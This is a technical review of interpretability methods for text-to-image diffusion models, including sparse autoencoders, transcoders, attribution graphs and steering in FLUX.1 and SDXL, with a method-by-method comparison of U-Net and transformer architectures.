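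The team solved most of the problem by whitening the states first. Whitening rotates the states so that their components are uncorrelated, subtracts each component's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the cat-and-dog example, it would divide the first number by 100, so both numbers would count equally. With whitening, fewer than 30% of the features were dead. Rescaling the original coordinates without the rotation worked about as well, as one would expect if the large directions coincide with coordinates. However, whitening also enlarges directions that barely vary. Some of these may contain only noise, and the autoencoder may waste features on them.

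### Testing what the features mean

To interpret a feature, Shabalin and colleagues took the images that activated it most, marked the active regions in blue, and had the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash describe what the regions had in common. The model then judged how well the description fitted each image, one at a time.

The autoencoder's features generally scored higher than individual neurons from the feed-forward network, although a few neurons scored extremely well. A simpler method, which builds its dictionary from stored examples of the model's states, scored about the same as the autoencoder. On inspection, the simpler method's features tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The automatic score doesn't capture this difference. It is also based on each feature's strongest activations,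 so it is little help in interpreting weaker ones.

To steer the image, the team added a feature's direction to the image tokens in a chosen area. The effect often matched the feature's description, but usually only when the prompt was already related to it. For example, a feature for anime style changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details. The team gave examples but no success rates, so it is unclear how often steering works.

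Steering worked best when limited to the first five of seven steps, while steering at every step caused visible artefacts. The training data may be part of the reason. Most of the autoencoders were trained on one-step generation at 256 × 256 pixels, where the input is pure noise and there are only 256 image tokens. Directions learned from this data may not suit the partly finished images of later steps. The revised version of the paper has the same limits and leaves text tokens, other resolutions and FLUX.1-dev to future work.

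### Finding a feature for a requested change

Finding the right feature among tens of thousands is hard, so *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) searches by text. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, each from a different image, and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space. A query such as "red dress" then retrieves the feature whose average is closest to the query's embedding. Since this can retrieve a feature for dresses instead of redness, *D-Scope* also tries subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching.

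Researchers trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three kinds of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the input. As in Flux, an autoencoder could reconstruct states accurately while using only a small part of its dictionary.

In a benchmark of 1,000 edits, they added the retrieved direction only to the tokens of the target object. Subtracting the reference text before searching changed the image more towards the request, but wasn't consistently better at preserving the rest of the picture. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the gain from a direction computed from the states of paired source and target images. This figure is probably optimistic, because they picked the best steering strength for each case after seeing the results. In addition, SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the edit,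 so its errors can count as successes.

### Tracing how features affect each other

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how they got there. Between two such points lie feed-forward layers, whose nonlinear computation mixes many features together. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues replace these layers with transcoders. Where an autoencoder reconstructs a state from itself, a transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts its output, using a large set of features of which few are active at once:

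$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and $x_t$ is the layer's input after a learned adjustment for the denoising step. Without this adjustment, the text transcoder in block 6 had about twice the error, and the one in block 12 needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features. The image transcoders performed about equally well with or without it. TIDE, an earlier sparse autoencoder for diffusion transformers, also takes the denoising step into account.

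The team trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1-schnell, one for each stream in blocks 0 to 15, with 49,152 features each. They also trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders at blocks 6, 12 and 18 to compare the two. With similar numbers of active features, the transcoders were as accurate as the autoencoders or slightly more so.

The features become more abstract with depth. In block 6, text features respond to particular phrases, and image features to edges and colours. Block 12 has image features for bicycles, cat eyes, shadows and reflections. By block 18, image features respond to layout, such as the surface that objects stand on, while most of the text features examined respond to the end-of-prompt token. Mazur and colleagues take this as a sign that the text stream has lost most of its specific content by then. But a transcoder describes only what one feed-forward layer adds, so the words'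 meanings may still be in the residual stream.

To find what causes a feature to activate, the team runs the model once and freezes its nonlinear parts at the values they took in that run. The target feature's score before the ReLU, $h^*$, then becomes a plain sum of contributions plus a constant. Feature $j$ in an earlier block contributes

$$A_j = z_j\,\big(g_2(e)\odot \nabla h^*\big)^{\top} d_j,$$

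where $z_j$ is its activation, $d_j$ the direction it writes, $g_2(e)$ the feed-forward gate, and $\nabla h^*$ the sensitivity of $h^*$ to changes in the stream after that block. Repeating this for the most influential sources builds a graph of features that affect other features. Each graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU.

### How faithful the graphs are

The transcoders leave 4% to 30% of the variance in the image layers' outputs unexplained, but only about 0.1% to 1.1% for the text layers. Replacing all 32 layers at once produced final latents with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The composition mostly stayed the same, but textures and small objects changed.

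The graphs avoid this drift by adding each transcoder's error back in as a separate term, which makes the total match the real model but leaves part of it unexplained. In the pruned graph for an image feature, other features account for only 46% of the sum on average, and error terms for 30%. In graphs for text features, other features account for 84%.

A stricter test compares the graphs' predictions with the behavior of the unmodified model. In each of 86 graphs, the team removed the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured how the other features changed. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 in graphs of image features and 0.55 in graphs of text features, compared with 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The graphs are a useful guide to which features matter, though all 86 came from the paper's own case studies rather than a random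 sample.

### Why a white stop sign comes out red

FLUX.1-schnell often draws a red stop sign when the prompt is "a white stop sign". Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature in block 10 that responds to red areas of any object. In the graph for this feature, text features associated with red things are active on the words "stop sign" and raise its score, while features for "white" lower it. For example, if the features associated with red things contributed 5 and the "white" features contributed −3, the total would be 2 and the red feature would be active.

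The team then multiplied the red feature's activation by −80. On three prompts with similar problems, this produced the requested colour in only a minority of images. When they also did the same to three of the associated text features, 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt had the right colour.

Multiplying a feature by −80 reverses its usual contribution and makes it 80 times as large, whereas switching the feature off would mean multiplying by 0. The graph describes the model in its normal state, so the success of such a strong intervention is only weak evidence that the graph's account of the mechanism is correct.

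Changing four features instead of one could also help no matter which features they are, so the team compared several ways of choosing the three extra features, using eight prompts with 30 images each. An annotator labelled the results without knowing which method had produced them.

| Features multiplied by −80 | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
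| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Someone with only a sparse autoencoder could use any of the selection rules except the graph. The best of these, which chooses features often active alongside the target, does nearly as well as the graph on colour, and the difference is not statistically significant. But the graph destroys fewer objects, and one prompt, for a blue strawberry, accounts for 30 of its roughly 33 failures. All the features compared come from the transcoders, so the experiment doesn't show whether *DifFRACT* beats steering with sparse autoencoder features.

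The advantage was larger on FLUX.1-dev. Among images that were red without intervention, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9% of cases and destroyed the object in 7.2%, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for the best other rule. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features also did better, but they destroyed a third of the objects. A vision-language model judged both tests. On schnell, its judgements had shown a smaller difference in destroyed objects than the human annotator's did.

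Graphs can also point to features that a search by activation would miss. For "a baseball bat on a table", the graph includes text features that respond to words such as "batter" and "glove" but not to "baseball bat". Suppressing these features left a bat-shaped object, but in 87.5% of images annotators no longer recognised it as a baseball bat. The figure was only 37.5% when the vision-language model evaluated the images, because it still detected a bat in many of them.

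Knowing what activates a feature isn't always enough to control the image. Given prompts like "a room without a cat", schnell drew no cat in 8.75% of images, and amplifying the text features for emptiness raised this only to 12.5%. With prompts for five objects, amplifying the features for "five" increased the average number drawn from 5.3 to 6.4.

### The shift from prompt to image

The team built graphs for 20 image features at four noise levels to see how the sources of influence change during generation. The table shows the average share of influence from the image stream, and the rest comes from the text stream.

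| Noise level $t$ | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| About 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
| About 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| About 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

In both versions of Flux, most of the shift happens before the noise level reaches 0.75, which in schnell is the second of four steps. Some shift is inevitable, because at $t=1$ the image tokens contain only noise. The prompt also still affects later steps indirectly, because the image tokens already contain information from it.

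An intervention supports this timing. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done in schnell's first two steps, but from none when done in the last two. Konovalova and colleagues similarly found that steering the text stream late has almost no effect. The text stream stays influential for longer in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so a steering schedule tuned on Flux may end too early for that model.

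### What the frozen model leaves out

The graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why one token attends to another. This is a serious omission for steering because Meral and colleagues' constant vectors probably work partly by making image tokens attend more to the prompt, and a graph with fixed attention weights cannot represent that change.

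Modulation is frozen too, so the text stream's share of influence doesn't include what the prompt contributes through the pooled CLIP embedding.

The graphs also cover only blocks 0 to 15. The last three double-stream blocks, including block 18, and all 38 single-stream blocks run as usual but are untraced. The effect of an intervention on a traced feature therefore passes through at least 41 untraced blocks before it reaches the image.

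## Transformers and U-Nets compared, method by method

Researchers had steered U-Nets and searched them for meaningful directions before diffusion transformers replaced U-Nets in most new image generators. Comparing the two architectures helps show which findings about Flux depend on its single residual stream.

### How a U-Net handles the running total

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which Stability AI released in 2023, is a typical U-Net. The first half of the network shrinks the image representation in stages, the middle section (the bottleneck) works at the lowest resolution, and the second half enlarges it again. The vectors also change width, from 320 numbers per position at the highest resolution to 1,280 at the lowest. The network combines convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, with 11 attention blocks, each made up of several transformer layers. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues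 (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write the update of such a block in the same form as a Flux block:

$$D_{\text{out}} = D_{\text{in}} + T(D_{\text{in}}, c)$$

Here $D$ is the state at all image positions and $c$ denotes the prompt embeddings. The sum continues only until the next change of width or resolution, where the network converts the whole state to a new format. These conversions are linear in Stable Diffusion's U-Nets, so one could in principle trace each update through them to the final layer. But a vector from one stretch of the network is the wrong size for another, whereas in FLUX.1 a vector of 3,072 numbers fits anywhere in the stream.

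In a U-Net, long shortcuts also carry states from the first half directly to layers of the same resolution in the second half. According to *Dynamic Importance in Diffusion U-Net for Enhanced Image Synthesis* (2025), earlier work (FreeU) found that the main path mostly removes noise, while the shortcuts supply fine detail. If a researcher skips a layer in the middle, the shortcuts still deliver the earlier states unchanged. A small effect from skipping a layer is therefore even weaker evidence than in Flux that the layer does little.

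Surkov and colleagues removed the updates of SDXL's attention blocks one at a time on five prompts. Removing a block late in the first half of the network changed the composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Removing one in the second half took away most colour and texture. Removing the middle block had a subtle effect that was hard to describe. The evidence is pictures without scores, but the results resemble those in FLUX.1, where bypassing layer 18 changes the image's structure and bypassing layer 56 changes its texture.

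The last difference is how the prompt enters the network. In SDXL, image positions attend to each other through self-attention and to the text through cross-attention. The text embeddings stay the same throughout the network, and each cross-attention layer outputs a weighted average of text values alone. In Flux's joint attention, one can still calculate the text's contribution, but its size depends on how much attention goes to the image tokens.

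Prompt information enters Stable Diffusion 1.4 only through cross-attention. SDXL also receives a pooled prompt embedding along with the time step, much as FLUX.1 does, so Gaintseva and colleagues' description of cross-attention as the only entry point does not hold for SDXL.

### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh reported in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022) that adding vectors to the bottleneck's activations, which they called h-space, can edit images. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the example of a difference vector that adds a smile.

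Kwon and colleagues used the altered activations for only part of each sampling step. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out the formula. Each step combines an estimate of the clean image with an estimate of the noise, and only the first uses the altered activations. In Flux's notation, the step is

$$x_{t-\Delta} = (1-t+\Delta)\,\hat x_0 + (t-\Delta)\,\hat\varepsilon,$$

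with $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\hat v$ and $\hat\varepsilon = x_t + (1-t)\hat v$. Suppose steering shifts the velocity by $\delta$. If both estimates use the shifted velocity, the two effects mostly cancel and the latent moves by $-\Delta\,\delta$. If only $\hat x_0$ uses it, the latent moves by $-t(1-t+\Delta)\,\delta$. At $t=0.5$ with 28 steps, the second movement is about 7.5 times as large. This agrees with the finding in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that the asymmetric step amplifies edits but is not necessary for them.

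Researchers still use h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses it to guide style and reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters at every time step. The bottleneck may matter less in SDXL, where Surkov and colleagues found interventions on the middle attention block less effective than those on the other blocks they studied. However, they altered only that block's attention update, whereas h-space methods alter the bottleneck activation itself.

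FLUX.1 has no narrow middle, so its architecture doesn't suggest one obvious block to steer.

### Localising and steering through cross-attention

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Basu and colleagues gave selected cross-attention layers in U-Nets a different prompt to find the layers through which content such as an artist's style enters the image. Each of these layers reads the same text embeddings, so replacing them at one layer can't change the text input of later layers. When Zarei, Basu and colleagues swapped prompts in FLUX, the replacement may have spread to later layers in this way.

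Gaintseva and colleagues' method, CASteer, also relies on cross-attention. It computes one mean-difference vector per cross-attention layer, averaged over all image positions, from 50 pairs of prompts for a character and 210 for a concept such as nudity. To remove a concept, it measures how far each position's output $c$ points along the vector $s$ (of length 1) and subtracts twice that amount:

$$c' = c - 2\,(s^{\top}c)\,s$$

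If $s=(1,0)$ and $c=(3,4)$, the result is $(-3,4)$. The concept's component changes sign and the output keeps its length. A variant applies the correction only where $s^{\top}c$ is positive, to leave positions without the concept unchanged.

The researchers ran this variant on two U-Nets and on SANA, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention. The nudity detections come from the I2P benchmark, which was also used to test SHIFT. The CLIP scores are on a larger scale than SHIFT's and aren't comparable.

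| Model | Backbone | Nudity detections, before and after | Match with "Snoopy", before and after | Change to Pikachu images (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 646 → 7 | 78.5 → 48.5 | 34.4 |
| SDXL | U-Net | 282 → 26 | 74.3 → 48.6 | 28.3 |
| SANA | Transformer | 91 → 2 | 79.7 → 48.2 | 46.0 |

CASteer removes Snoopy about equally well from all three models, so the method seems to depend on cross-attention rather than on the U-Net's structure. Removing Snoopy changes images of Pikachu most in SANA, but because SANA is the only transformer tested, this may have nothing to do with the architecture. Gaintseva and colleagues did not test models without cross-attention, such as Flux.

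Measuring the concept at each position is essential to the method. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the vector everywhere in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the match with "Snoopy" only to 72.7, and it changed images of Mickey Mouse more than the adaptive version did (FID 141 against 93). Increasing the fixed strength would probably damage other subjects before it removed Snoopy.

### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell

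Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of network. Most of their study concerns SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL distilled to run in one to four steps. An appendix describes a smaller experiment on FLUX.1-schnell.

| | SDXL Turbo | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Updates of 4 of the 11 attention blocks | Image-token updates of block 18 |
| Number of training vectors | 384 million per block | About 410 million |
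| Features | 5,120 per block | 12,288 |
| Features active at once | 160 in the best version | 20 |
| Where steering adds a feature | The block it came from | Every block from 18 onwards |
| Evidence | 296 edits in nine categories, plus examples | Examples only |

For SDXL Turbo, the team built a benchmark from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. Both images start from the same noise. A segmentation model outlines the pig and the bunny, and the team adds the features most specific to the pig and subtracts those most specific to the bunny. Two scores measure how well the result matches the pig prompt and how much it differs from the original picture.

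In eight of the nine categories, transferring autoencoder features matched the new prompt better than transferring individual neurons or copying the whole update, for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere. Copying the whole update was still highly effective. As more features were transferred, the autoencoder's results approached those of the whole update, which suggests that the autoencoder's main advantage is finer control.

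Edits to colour, material, background and style mostly used features from up.0.1, a block in the second half of the U-Net, while edits to objects mostly used features from its neighbour, up.0.0. Surkov and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, but the counts measure how often a block's features rank highly by activation, not how much each block changes the image. Few features came from the block whose removal altered the whole composition, perhaps because the benchmark mostly tests changes within an outlined area.

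On FLUX.1-schnell, the team chose block 18 because its activations had larger norms than those of other layers. They also report that informal ablation, patching and steering experiments all suggested this block was important. These results offer some support, but the team published no scores for them, and a large update could explain all three.

Because Flux's residual stream has a constant width, the team could steer it by adding the same feature to the output of every block from 18 to 56, 39 blocks in all. They found that this gave high-quality results. In SDXL, a feature from the bottleneck would not fit the 640-number states elsewhere in the network. Later blocks in Flux may dilute or overwrite a single addition, which could explain why so many were needed, but the examples don't show how much a single addition would achieve.

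Features from both autoencoders, trained on one-step generation, also worked over more steps and in related models. The SDXL Turbo features worked in ordinary SDXL, and the Flux features in FLUX.1-dev with 25 steps. Ordinary SDXL needed one adjustment because its guidance combines a run with the prompt and a run without it:

$$\tilde v = v_{\varnothing} + w\,(v_c - v_{\varnothing})$$

Suppose a feature shifts a prediction by $\delta$. Adding it to both runs shifts the result by $\delta$, adding it only to the run with the prompt shifts it by $w\delta$, and also subtracting it from the other run shifts it by $(2w-1)\delta$. At $w=5$, the shifts are $\delta$, $5\delta$ and $9\delta$. In the team's example, a tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when added to both runs, even at double strength. FLUX.1-dev normally needs only one run per step, so it avoids this problem.

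### What image features reveal about each backbone

In *Revelio* (ICCV 2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram compare the features of three U-Nets with those of DiT, an early diffusion transformer. They add noise to photographs, run each model on them, with an empty prompt if it takes text, and train a small classifier on the states of one layer. In the table, the classifier identifies the breed of a cat or dog. The noise level runs from 0 for a clean image to 1,000 for pure noise.

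| Model | Backbone | Layer | Accuracy at noise level 25 | Accuracy at noise level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | Bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | Second half | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net | Bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net | Second half | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | U-Net on pixels | Bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
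| DeepFloyd-IF | U-Net on pixels | Second half | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| DiT | Transformer | Block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | Transformer | Block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

At the lower noise level, the best transformer layer does exactly as well as the best U-Net layer. Within the U-Nets, however, the bottleneck does much worse than the second half. Low resolution may be part of the reason, since Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has only 8 × 8 positions for a 512-pixel image. But for coarser categories such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck's autoencoder features separated the classes best. In DiT, the middle of the network was best for telling breeds apart.

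Kim and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on both backbones, averaging each image's states over all positions. To measure how closely a feature corresponds to one class, they took the ten images that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers. The lowest average standard deviation was 8.59 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9.05 for DiT. This is a poor measure because it treats breeds 1 and 2 as more alike than breeds 1 and 37, although the numbering is arbitrary. The dataset has 37 breeds, and ten random images would score about 10, so neither result is far from chance, and the classifier gives better evidence.

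In the third comparison, each position is coloured by its values along the three directions of greatest variance. Stable Diffusion's maps show distinct objects and their parts, while DiT's colours blend across the picture. Kim and colleagues conclude that DiT contains less spatial information. But a few dimensions with very large variance, like those in Flux, could dominate such a map and hide information in the other dimensions. Helbling and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell's attention outputs to locate objects quite accurately, so transformers can hold detailed spatial information.

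### The five methods side by side

None of these studies directly compares decoding or head attribution across the two architectures, but the architectures suggest what to expect. A state from SDXL's bottleneck has the wrong width and resolution for the final layer, so a lens would need an extra map to convert it. Researchers have instead used the rest of the network as the decoder. Surkov and colleagues use an empty prompt, switch on one feature in a block and turn off the block's other features. Gaintseva and colleagues replace every cross-attention output with a concept's steering vector, and the resulting picture shows that concept. The network fills in the rest of the picture, so a control picture is useful. With Surkov and colleagues' random seed, the empty prompt alone gives what looks like a painted landscape.

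Calculating the direct effect of a U-Net head requires following its output through every later linear transformation. Cross-attention simplifies one part of the analysis, though, because a cross-attention head's output comes entirely from the text.

| Method | U-Net | Diffusion transformer such as FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Easier to relate a layer to a level of detail. Harder to interpret small effects, because shortcuts go around the skipped layer. | Easier to run the same test on every block. Harder to separate lost content from errors in later blocks. |
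| Decoding | Easier to turn a state into a picture with the rest of the network. Harder to use the final layer, because widths and resolutions differ. | Easier to apply the final layer at any depth. Harder to know whether early states suit it. |
| Heads | Easier to isolate what a cross-attention head reads from the prompt. Harder to trace its output to the final layer. | Easier to calculate each head's share of the velocity. Harder to separate text from image in joint attention. |
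| Steering | Easier to target the prompt's influence in cross-attention, or the image in the bottleneck. Harder to reuse a vector at another width. | Easier to add one vector at many depths. Harder to confine the change, because text and image affect each other. |
| Dictionaries | Easier to compare a few blocks with different roles. Harder to share features between blocks. | Easier to use one width throughout. Harder to train on raw states that a few dimensions dominate. |

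### Other differences between the models

SDXL and FLUX.1 differ in more than their architecture. FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters and SDXL's U-Net has about 2.6 billion. SDXL predicts the noise, while FLUX.1 predicts a velocity. SDXL uses two CLIP text encoders, and FLUX.1 uses T5 and one CLIP encoder. Their fast versions also come from different distillation methods.

Distillation is probably the least serious of these problems. Surkov and colleagues' features carry over from SDXL Turbo to ordinary SDXL, and SHIFT's vectors carry over from schnell to dev. Gaintseva and colleagues' vectors for SDXL and SANA also come from the distilled versions. Training data and text encoders may matter more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 differ mainly in these two respects, yet their bottlenecks differ by 13 percentage points in *Revelio*, far more than the best layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT do.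 DiT may also have had an advantage at recognising pets because it was trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds.

The training objective alone can change where useful features appear. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with the same architecture to predict the noise, the clean image, or the difference between them, which is the velocity that Flux predicts. They kept the weighting of noise levels the same across the models. They tested each layer by using its states to match points between two photographs, such as the same ear on two different cats.

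Accuracy rose and then fell with depth. The rise began later when the target was the velocity. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because the early blocks then have to extract and store information about both the noise and the image. Replacing each kind of information with random noise gave mixed results, so this explanation is less certain than the delay. It made little difference whether the noisy inputs followed a straight path, as in Flux, or the older curved one.

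If a U-Net that predicts noise and a transformer that predicts velocity develop features at different depths, their different prediction targets could be part of the reason. Meng and colleagues tested only transformers much smaller than Flux, a limitation they acknowledge.

Adding one trained linear layer to the test helped most in the late layers, so those layers still held much of the useful information in a form that was harder to read. This calls into question the usual explanation for the fall in scores there, that the features become too fine-grained for the task. A layer that scores badly without a trained decoder may still contain the relevant information.

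*All are Worth Words* (2022) comes closer to a fair comparison of architectures. It introduces U-ViT, a transformer with the long skip connections of a U-Net, and compares it with a U-Net on the same images, with the same optimiser settings and almost the same computation per run. U-ViT had a better FID without guidance (6.58 against 10.69) and a slightly better one with guidance (2.29 against 2.66). FID measures image quality, so these results don't show how the models' hidden states differ.

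The same approach would suit interpretability research, because *U-REPA* (2025) notes that U-ViT keeps the U-Net's overall layout without reducing the resolution. Researchers could train a U-Net, a U-ViT and a plain transformer on the same data with the same target, then skip layers in each. If the U-ViT tolerated skipped middle layers as well as the U-Net did, and the plain transformer did not, the shortcuts would probably be the reason.
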